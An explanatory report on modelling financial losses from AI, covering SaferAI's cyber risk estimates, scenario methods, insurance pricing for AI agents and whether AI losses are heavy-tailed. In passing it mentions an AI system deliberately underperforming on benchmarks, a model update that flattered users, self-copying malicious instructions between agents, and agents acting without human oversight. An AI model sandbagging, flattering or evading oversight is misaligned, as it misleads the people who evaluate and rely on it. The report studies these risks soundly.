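SaferAI first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, from incident reports, statistics and case studies. Experts then estimated each factor again for attackers with access to an AI system, assuming that a particular hacking task was the hardest one the system could reliably solve. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks with 40 tasks each.

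Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of their time. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached, nine took part, and they covered only ransomware against small firms. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with a group discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used estimates from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five experts.

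### Beta distributions and PERT curves

For each factor, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They also stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the range contained the true value. SaferAI fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

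SaferAI used the expert's best guess as the most likely value of the PERT distribution. It fitted the distribution's minimum and maximum around the expert's range, rather than treating that range as absolute limits, and kept the minimum above zero.

Murray and colleagues chose beta distributions partly because they can skew strongly in either direction and are convenient for updating probabilities with new data. They also valued the bounded support, which they describe as "completely preventing unrealistic or impossible estimates". They mention lognormal and gamma distributions as alternatives for costs, but kept to one family throughout for simplicity.

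That reason is strong for probabilities but weak for damage, which has no known maximum. In the running example, the fitted PERT has a maximum of about $200 million, although the expert never said $300 million was impossible.

### PERT and lognormal products compared

An invented example shows how much the choice of input distribution matters when a model multiplies several quantities. Suppose 10 to 100 attackers each make 1 to 10 attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each successful attack causes $1 million to $10 million of damage. These are 90% ranges, and the most likely value in each is a third of the upper end. The second row of the table raises the upper end of the damage range to $100 million and the most likely damage to $10 million. The figures are 99.9th percentiles of expected yearly harm, assuming the three quantities are independent.

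| Damage per successful attack | PERT, ranges as absolute limits | PERT, fitted to the ranges | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $350 million | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $1 million to $100 million | $2.7 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

With three tenfold ranges, the lognormal figure is only about a third higher than the fitted PERT figure. An extreme product usually requires all three quantities to be fairly high at once. To reach $1.3 billion, each needs to be about 11 times its lower bound. That is just above the expert's upper figure, where the two curves still nearly agree. Treating the ranges as absolute limits shortens the tail far more than choosing PERT over a lognormal does.

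The choice of curve matters more when one range is much wider than the others. In the second row, a lognormal draw with a $20 billion loss typically has damage of about $340 million per attack, which the fitted PERT cannot produce. SaferAI's experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the PERT assumption probably matters most for more capable AI systems.

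### Expected harm and yearly losses

Each run of SaferAI's simulation draws one value for every uncertain factor and multiplies them to get an expected yearly harm, without simulating individual attacks. Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness comes from uncertainty about the parameters, and the language model is likewise instructed to express uncertainty about an estimate, not variation within a population. The resulting curve therefore shows which values of the average yearly harm are plausible, not the distribution of yearly losses.

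Suppose the analyst in the running example knew for certain that an event has a 10% yearly chance and that severity follows the fitted lognormal. A simulation like SaferAI's would return $2.7 million on every run, but the actual yearly loss would be zero in nine years out of ten and more than $260 million in about one year in a thousand.

Expected harm is a good guide to the yearly total when a year contains many independent losses of moderate spread. With a sigma of 1.40, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 8% of its mean if there are 1,000 successful attacks a year on average, and 84% if there are ten. With a sigma of 2.41, which fits the Cyentia Institute's 2025 figures, it is 58% even with 1,000 attacks. Expected harm may therefore be an adequate guide for phishing, but it is a poor one for rare sabotage of power stations.

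The methodology paper says its results can support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. Strictly, the simulation gives the probability that *expected* annual damages exceed $Y. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm itself exceeds a given amount. A two-stage simulation, which the methodology paper lists as a possible extension, could provide this probability.

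The methodology paper says that total risk is likely to be underestimated if losses are fat-tailed, and recommends modelling tail risks separately. The cyber paper identifies damage per attack as a factor that probably has a fat tail. In principle a mean includes rare catastrophes, but experts find it hard to account for them by intuition. Losses above $100 million contribute about 40% of the running example's mean severity of $27 million, so an expert who left them out would put the mean at about $16 million. A wider range around $16 million would still be centred too low.

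### Dependence in SaferAI's models

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert. This creates some dependence between the factors, because an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently high results. It also averages the experts' probabilities, which keeps more of the tail than averaging their bounds would.

Murray and colleagues leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. This omission lowers the estimated mean. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 10 or 100, each attacker makes one attempt, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The average number of successful attacks is 6.9 if the number of attackers and the chance of success are independent, and 10.3 if their high values always occur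 together.

They also identify a common cause of error that could affect all nine scenarios. The estimates assume that benchmarks measure what an AI system can do. If the testers failed to draw out the system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperformed, every scenario would understate the risk, and pooling the scenarios would not reduce that error.

### Language-model estimates

Murray and colleagues compared the experts' and the language model's estimates for the ransomware scenario for small firms. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, their product would be 2.7% of the experts' figure. The actual gap between the two estimates of the increase in risk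 from AI exceeded a factor of ten in places.

The experts' distribution of total risk also had a longer upper tail. The other eight scenarios have only language-model estimates, so they may understate both the size of the risk and its spread. The comparison doesn't show whether the experts' or the language model's estimates are closer to the truth, because nobody has observed the real values.

The width of a range can change the apparent direction of AI's effect. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated expected harm was lower with the AI systems available in late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to its ranges for attackers with AI, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attackers without it. For example, a PERT distribution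 with a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $10 million and a maximum of $200 million has a mean of $40 million. If the maximum is reduced to $50 million and the most likely value stays the same, the mean falls to $15 million.

SaferAI also tested whether a cybersecurity expert would notice false estimates. It altered three of 12 probabilities and their written justifications, and warned the expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three altered values. For the step in which attackers run their own code, SaferAI had replaced a best guess of 50% with 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. The test is some evidence that a reviewer can catch large errors in probabilities, but it involved one person and did not cover the damage estimates, where the tail is most uncertain.

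Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for showing which assumptions most affect a result than for setting a reserve at the 99.9th percentile.

### Adding events nobody has recorded

SaferAI's selection of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address the events that such a selection misses. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Their procedure moves events from the last group into the second:

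1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The analyst adds the result to the estimate from observed events, and the teams start on another story.

The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and insurers have to estimate their losses.

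The loss model is a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each has a random severity. The expected yearly loss from each type of event is its yearly rate multiplied by its mean severity, and the analyst adds these up across the observed and imagined types. An analyst who does not write scenarios still has some probability π of thinking of a given catastrophe, so their estimate omits, on average, (1 − π) × its rate × its mean severity.

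Suppose the organisation in the running example adds an imagined event with a 0.2% yearly chance and a loss of $10 billion. The mean yearly loss rises from $2.7 million to $22.7 million. The 99th percentile rises from $60 million to about $72 million, and the 99.9th rises from $260 million to $10 billion. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of the event unaided would understate the mean by $16 million on average. Omitting one scenario can therefore affect the results more than the choice between a lognormal and a Pareto for the events already in the model.

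The paper gives the exponential as a simple example of a severity distribution, but allows any distribution with a finite mean whose moments come from a moment-generating function, the mean of exp(t × loss) as a function of t. For heavy-tailed losses that mean is infinite at every positive t, so the condition would normally exclude the lognormal and the Pareto. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless say the framework can handle distributions with massive extremes. The insurance literature has methods for such distributions, but an analyst who used one could not rely on all of the paper's stated assumptions.

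In the basic model, severities are also independent draws from one distribution and do not depend on how often events happen. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' estimates but assumes they average to zero. The evidence on overconfident ranges gives little reason to expect this for losses nobody has seen. The paper also considers the opposite danger, that frightening stories lead to exaggerated estimates, and argues that a separate, sceptical group of underwriters can correct them.

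### Underwriting AI agents

Two papers from 2026 model a narrower kind of loss, from AI agents that edit files, change databases or send messages on a firm's behalf. In June, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, proposed pricing insurance from the record of what an agent did on a particular task for a particular customer. The expected claim is:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × mean of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

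Here p is the chance of a claim, v is a discount for how clearly the agent caused the loss, r is the share the customer keeps, S is the severity, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. For a $10 million loss that is clearly the agent's fault, with a $1 million deductible, a $5 million limit and a 20% customer share, the insurer pays $4 million.

Xu and colleagues calculate severity from written rules based on the agent's actions, the type of task, the customer and the value of the exposed assets. They say no claims histories for AI agents are available, so they combine 25,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 real records of coding agents and 10,037 incidents from a public security database. On the simulated customers, their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. This result shows how well the method recovers losses generated by assumed rules, but real claims could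 follow a different distribution.

Their treatment of dependence is explicit. With a small probability q, a shared failure such as a faulty model update affects every customer at once. The variance of the average loss then approaches a fixed amount, however many customers the insurer has:

variance of the average → q × (1 − q) × (mean loss in a shared failure − mean loss otherwise)²

If a shared failure has a 1% chance of raising the average loss per customer from $100 to $10,000, the expected loss per customer is $199. But the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $985, however many customers the insurer adds. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers would need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for these failures.

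The paper's main theorem estimates how many past episodes an insurer needs for accurate pricing, assuming that losses are independent and have a maximum. The required number grows with the fourth power of that maximum, so doubling the maximum requires about 16 times as many episodes if nothing else changes. The theorem is therefore little help with rare, very large losses or with the shared failures that the paper also describes.

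*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) simulates 300 firms that choose whether to adopt AI and whether to insure it. The firms' losses are based on the real behaviour of an AI agent doing office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated workspace. A program checks each task for failures and rule violations, which a set of rules then converts into monetary losses. The simulation condenses 68,058 task runs into 30,000 records. Insurance contracts have deductibles, coverage limits and a share of the loss that the firm bears, and payments also depend on whether the insurer is solvent.

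By the end, 84% of firms had adopted AI with insurance, compared with 75% without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it. These averages come from three repetitions, with totals of four and 13 bankruptcies. The tasks can show how often an agent deletes the wrong file, but the conversion rules still determine what that mistake costs. All 300 firms buy from four AI vendors. In a real market, a fault at one such vendor could cause many claims at once.

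### Assumptions compared

| Model | Severity | Maximum | Dependence | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | PERT for uncertainty about mean damage | Fitted to each expert's range | All factors in a run from one expert; no link between success and number of attackers | Past incidents, nine experts for one scenario, language-model estimates |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Any distribution with a finite mean and a moment-generating function | None required | Independent severities, unrelated to frequency | Underwriters' estimates for written scenarios |
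| Xu and colleagues | Rules based on actions, task, customer and assets | Policy limit on the insurer's payment | Shared failure that affects all customers | Simulated episodes, agent records, security incidents |
| Yuan and colleagues | Rules applied to failures in test tasks | Coverage limit on the insurer's payment | Firms share four vendors and influence one another's decisions | 68,058 test runs by an AI agent |

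None of the four bases its severity curve on recorded losses caused by AI. SaferAI's maximum limits an expert's belief about average damage, while the policy limits in the two insurance papers cap what an insurer pays. Neither shows the total harm an AI system could cause.

### Biological misuse and loss of control

SaferAI intends its method to extend to biological weapons and to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. For biological misuse, Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts from a hypothetical test result. Righetti and Halstead ask, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. An answer would supply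 the frequency for a loss curve, but the analyst would still need a severity distribution for the deaths and economic damage.

The lack of recent biological attacks also puts an upper bound on their past frequency. If no attack of a given kind has happened in 30 comparable years, the 95% upper confidence bound on a constant yearly rate is about 10%. This bound does not apply to severity, and the past rate may not hold once AI makes attacks easier.

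According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues' risk assessment for AI places harm and likelihood in broad bands instead of using a continuous severity curve, with harm ranging from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude, which suits the available evidence better than a precise percentile would. But a tenfold band for severity leaves the expected loss uncertain by up to a factor of ten, even if the probability is known.

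Loss of control is harder to fit into SaferAI's method because there is no historical, non-AI baseline to adjust. Experts can start from past ransomware attacks and judge how AI changes their number, success and cost, but they would have to estimate the probability and damage of loss of control directly.

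## Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed or unbounded

SaferAI warned that losses from AI may be fat-tailed, but it had no recorded AI losses to check this against. Discussions of the subject often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence: that AI losses vary widely in size, that their tail follows a power law, and that they have no practical limit.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

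In the Cyentia Institute's 2025 figures, the 95th percentile of cyber losses is 53 times the median. A lognormal distribution can vary that widely and still have a finite mean and variance. Testing whether losses vary widely takes few observations, since with 30 losses from a lognormal, the standard error of the estimated sigma is about 13% of its value.

A power law describes only the far tail. Evidence for one would be that the tail index, alpha, stays about the same as the analyst raises the threshold through several tenfold bands of loss. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly alpha divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold, so distinguishing an alpha of 1.2 from 1 takes about 140 such losses. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, the full dataset needs about 2,800 losses with known costs.

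Losses have no practical limit if any maximum is too high to affect the figure the analyst wants. Evidence of whether such a limit exists has to come from physical facts, contracts and balance sheets, and the answer depends on whose losses the model describes. Losses that follow a power law can still have a practical limit, such as when a firm can lose no more than its assets.

### The losses on record

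People have catalogued thousands of AI incidents but estimated the cost of very few. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors, but had no data on costs. Incident databases also rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

Insurers' records don't provide the missing data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no published claims history for any product that explicitly covers AI. Two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had offered such cover for less than two years. Xu and colleagues had to check the severity scale in their pricing model against losses from other fields,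 ranging from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar failures of payment systems.

A few cases do have figures. The first three below come from aicentral's *The coverage gap*, and the last from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

| Case | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount | One passenger's discount | A ruling against the airline |
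| Fraudsters impersonated colleagues of staff at the engineering firm Arup in a deepfake video call | £20 million | Money transferred |
| Google's AI search feature invented a lawsuit against the solar company Wolf River Electric | $25 million in lost sales, more than $110 million sought | The company's own claims |
| Anthropic settled a lawsuit | $1.5 billion | The agreed settlement |

These cases support the claim that AI losses vary widely. If the airline's discount was worth $500, Arup lost about 50,000 times as much. But the cases provide almost no evidence about the shape of the tail, because journalists and lawyers picked them for being notable. They also mix very different events, such as a fraud by people using AI as a tool and a false statement an AI system produced by itself. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded incidents,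 while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. A curve fitted to court cases would therefore describe different harms from one fitted to incidents.

### The argument for a heavy tail

The argument for heavy-tailed AI losses is that many users rely on the same model, agents act quickly and in large numbers, harm can spread from one system to another, and the stakes rise as people use AI for more important work. Much of the evidence comes from a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They conclude that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the largest ones, which is a weaker claim than that losses are already heavy-tailed.

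Many of the contributors have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, and the listed authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry call the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The report argues that firms should fear uninsured losses and that insurers can cover them, and AIUC gains if firms believe either claim.

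#### Shared models

Trout and colleagues say that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One change can thus reach much of the market at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Researchers have also shown that malicious instructions hidden in text can copy themselves from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues report that such attacks have only been demonstrated and have not caused a major loss.

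A fault in a shared model is a common shock to the firms that use it. This makes very large total losses more likely but does not by itself produce a power law. Suppose 10,000 firms use one model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update costs every firm $100,000. The exceedance curve has a single step, with a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and no chance of losing more. The total would follow a power law if either the number of firms affected or the losses of individual firms did. A power law in individual firms' losses is plausible, since Maillart and Sornette traced the heavy tail of data breaches to differences in the size of organisations.

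#### Speed and spread

Speed makes losses larger but doesn't necessarily make their tail heavy. If an agent's mistakes cost a constant amount per hour, and someone has the same chance of stopping it in each hour it runs, the final loss follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If a thousand such agents start and stop together, every loss is a thousand times larger, but the distribution is still exponential.

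Harm that spreads can change the shape. Suppose it starts at x0 and grows at a constant proportional rate g per day, because each affected system affects others. Defenders stop it at a constant rate h per day. The loss exceeds x only if nobody stops the harm during the ln(x / x0) / g days it takes to grow that large, so:

P(loss > x) = exp(−h × ln(x / x0) / g) = (x0 / x)^(h / g)

If harm grows exponentially at rate g and defenders have a constant chance per unit time, h, of stopping it, the final harm follows a Pareto distribution with an alpha of h / g. If harm doubles every day, g is 0.69. If defenders need one day on average to stop it (h = 1), alpha is 1.44. If they need two days (h = 0.5), alpha is 0.72 and the mean is infinite.

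The formula assumes that growth never slows and that defenders never get better at stopping it. In reality an attack runs out of vulnerable systems, and a large one attracts more defenders. If harm starts at $10,000, doubles daily and always ends within 14 days, no loss can exceed $164 million. Spread is therefore a reason to expect a power law over some range of losses, but not one that continues forever.

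METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 AI agents took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This supports the premise that agents can act in large numbers, but it doesn't show how fast harm could spread from one victim to the next or what the break-in cost, which would determine a tail index.

Trout and colleagues describe AI agents that talked and worked together without human oversight for at least nine days on a social network built for such agents. They add that such episodes have not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

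#### Rising stakes

Trout and colleagues also point to the growing severity of the worst incidents, from Air Canada's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. They think each lawsuit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. But the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution stays the same. In the running example, the largest of 100 losses has a median of $314 million, and the largest of 400 has a median of about $600 million.

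AIUC's index suggests that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use of the most advanced models grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

Higher stakes also shift the whole curve without changing its shape, so alpha stays the same even if every loss becomes ten times as large. The tail gets heavier only if AI adds a kind of loss that was previously absent or rare, which new capabilities could do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is evidence of what an attacker could do with such a model, but estimating the resulting losses still requires judgement.

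### The case against

No available dataset of AI losses comes close to the 140 large losses needed to estimate a tail index with useful precision. Collecting data for several more years may not solve this, because the dataset would combine losses from very different systems. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Anyone who gives a tail index for AI losses today has borrowed it from another field or assumed it.

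Most of the losses with known costs are also small for an insurer. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He worries about a failure in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues base their analysis of shared models on the same remarks, and Kalinich contributed to the AIUC report, so the three sources offer less independent support for the argument than they appear to.

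The absence of a major shared failure is weak evidence either way. If the yearly chance is constant, two years without such a failure is consistent, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 78% a year.

A better reason for doubt is that companies adapt their defences. Trout and colleagues note that model providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and that companies patch their systems quickly. Mozilla used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. In the model of spreading harm, faster defences raise h and therefore alpha.

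Backups help most when a model visibly stops working. Agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong answers, so nobody knows to switch to the backup. A flaw shared by all providers would also affect the backup. Backups are therefore a good reason to expect a thinner tail for losses from outages, but a weaker reason to expect one for losses from hidden errors.

### Which limit applies to whom

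Leung and colleagues say that the maximum loss from a failed model is unbounded "in the limit", because the number of insured firms that depend on the model is large and growing. This overstates the problem for an insurer because, if each policy has a limit, the insurer can never owe more than the sum of those limits for the year.

| Who bears the loss | What limits it | Size of the limit |
|---|---|---|
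| Insurer, one policy | Policy limit | $25 million at Armilla, $50 million at AIUC |
| Insurer, 1,000 such policies | Sum of the policy limits | $25 billion or $50 billion |
| AI developer | Insolvency | About $131 billion on hand at Anthropic |
| Society | Physical limits, such as the number of people alive | No agreed amount of money |

Gomes (2026) explains in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* that the insured absorbs any loss above a policy limit. For AI developers, that can be most of the loss. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while the lawsuits against it could cost it billions.

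A developer's own loss stops growing once it is insolvent. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing, gives the $131 billion figure. If a developer with that much money caused $1 trillion of harm, about 87% of the loss would fall on other people even if the developer paid out everything it had. The limit is also uncertain. A company can raise more money by selling shares, but its share price would probably collapse after a disaster, so the limit would fall as the loss grew.

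Losses to society can be far larger. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the US lost about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. Anthropic says in its registration statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this warning is not an estimate of how likely those risks are.

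When losses include mass death, the number of deaths has a maximum, but there is no agreed maximum for their value in money. If an analyst values each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as $80 quadrillion, or roughly 700 times the world's yearly output. That is more than twice the bound of 300 times yearly output that Fackler suggested for most losses. Another analyst might add the value of future generations, or object that such a figure has no meaning when nobody is left to pay. The same difficulty arose with the dismal theorem, and a larger dataset would not resolve it.

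### How insurers have responded

Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced three forms that insurers can add to general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

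These forms are optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes their rollout so far as limited. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so immediately. Some insurers instead use sublimits, which cap payments for AI claims below the policy's main limit, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

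An insurer could want these exclusions even if losses had a thin tail and a known maximum, so they don't show that insurers have seen a heavy tail. Dependence between firms' losses can be enough to make cover unattractive. In the example of the faulty update, the expected loss across the 10,000 firms is $10 million a year, but an insurer that covered them all would need $1 billion to survive the worst year in 200, which is 100 times the expected loss.

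Insurers may also lack the information to set a price, which would justify caution whether or not AI losses are heavy-tailed. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard criteria for insurability and strains five more. According to CSIS, the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how well those customers control them.

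The policies that insurers do sell are equally weak evidence of a thin tail. Each policy has a limit, so an insurer can sell it without estimating losses above that limit.

Proposals for larger losses reflect the capacity of private insurers. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, with governments covering the largest losses. They base this on the US system for nuclear accidents, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government acts as a backstop. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning in its registration statement that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover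 a catastrophic AI incident.

Another proposal is catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined event happens. Leung and colleagues explain that none exists for AI because nobody has agreed on a trigger. For instance, a bond that pays after a long outage might pay nothing when a model stays online but gives wrong answers. They also say that dependence on shared models would look less dangerous than they claim if a failure at a major model provider caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market.

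### What a modeller can defend

The evidence doesn't show which tail is correct, so a modeller should calculate the result under several and check whether the decision changes. Suppose the organisation in the running example faces its 10% yearly chance of an event because it uses AI agents, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The table shows how much the safeguard saves on average.

| Severity curve | Mean yearly loss | Average yearly saving | Worth $1 million a year? | Worth $2 million a year? |
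|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $2.7 million | $1.3 million | Yes | No |
| Log-logistic | $3.9 million | $1.9 million | Yes | No |
| Pareto, capped at $1 billion | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | Yes | No |
| Pareto, capped at $10 billion | $7.1 million | $3.6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto, capped at $100 billion | $16.6 million | $8.3 million | Yes | Yes |

If the safeguard costs $1 million, the organisation can buy it without settling the argument about tails. If it costs $2 million, whether to buy it depends on the choice of curve and cap. A single expected loss would not show this, so the modeller should present the whole table and say which assumption the decision depends on. An organisation with $500 million of assets could rule out the last two rows for its own losses, but a regulator could not.

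Catastrophes need separate scenarios, because a curve fitted to ordinary losses provides little information about them. Trout and colleagues recommend that each scenario define the event, explain how losses would spread and accumulate, and estimate the loss that has a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 chance of being exceeded in a year. Existing lists can provide a starting point. RAND identifies five ways in which AI losses could accumulate across types of insurance, and *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, groups AI events into six families.

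A scenario replaces the tail index with quantities that experts can judge more easily. For a failed model, these include the number of customers, the daily cost to each, the time until someone fixes the fault and the share of customers with a working backup. Suppose 10,000 customers each lose $20,000 a day:

| Type of failure | Days until fixed | Customers protected by a backup | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
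| Visible outage, no backups | 5 | 0% | $1 billion |
| Visible outage, most have backups | 5 | 80% | $200 million |
| Silent error | 30 | 0% | $6 billion |

The inputs are invented, but the modeller can use the table to decide what to ask experts. The loss grows sixfold if the fault goes unnoticed for a month, so an expert's time is better spent estimating how quickly customers would detect a silent error than estimating alpha. The modeller also has to remove such events from the ordinary severity curve, or the simulation will count them twice.

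For scenarios involving mass death, modellers should report the number of deaths, the estimated probability and the financial loss separately. If a decision requires a single amount, they should state the value placed on each life and show the result for several values.
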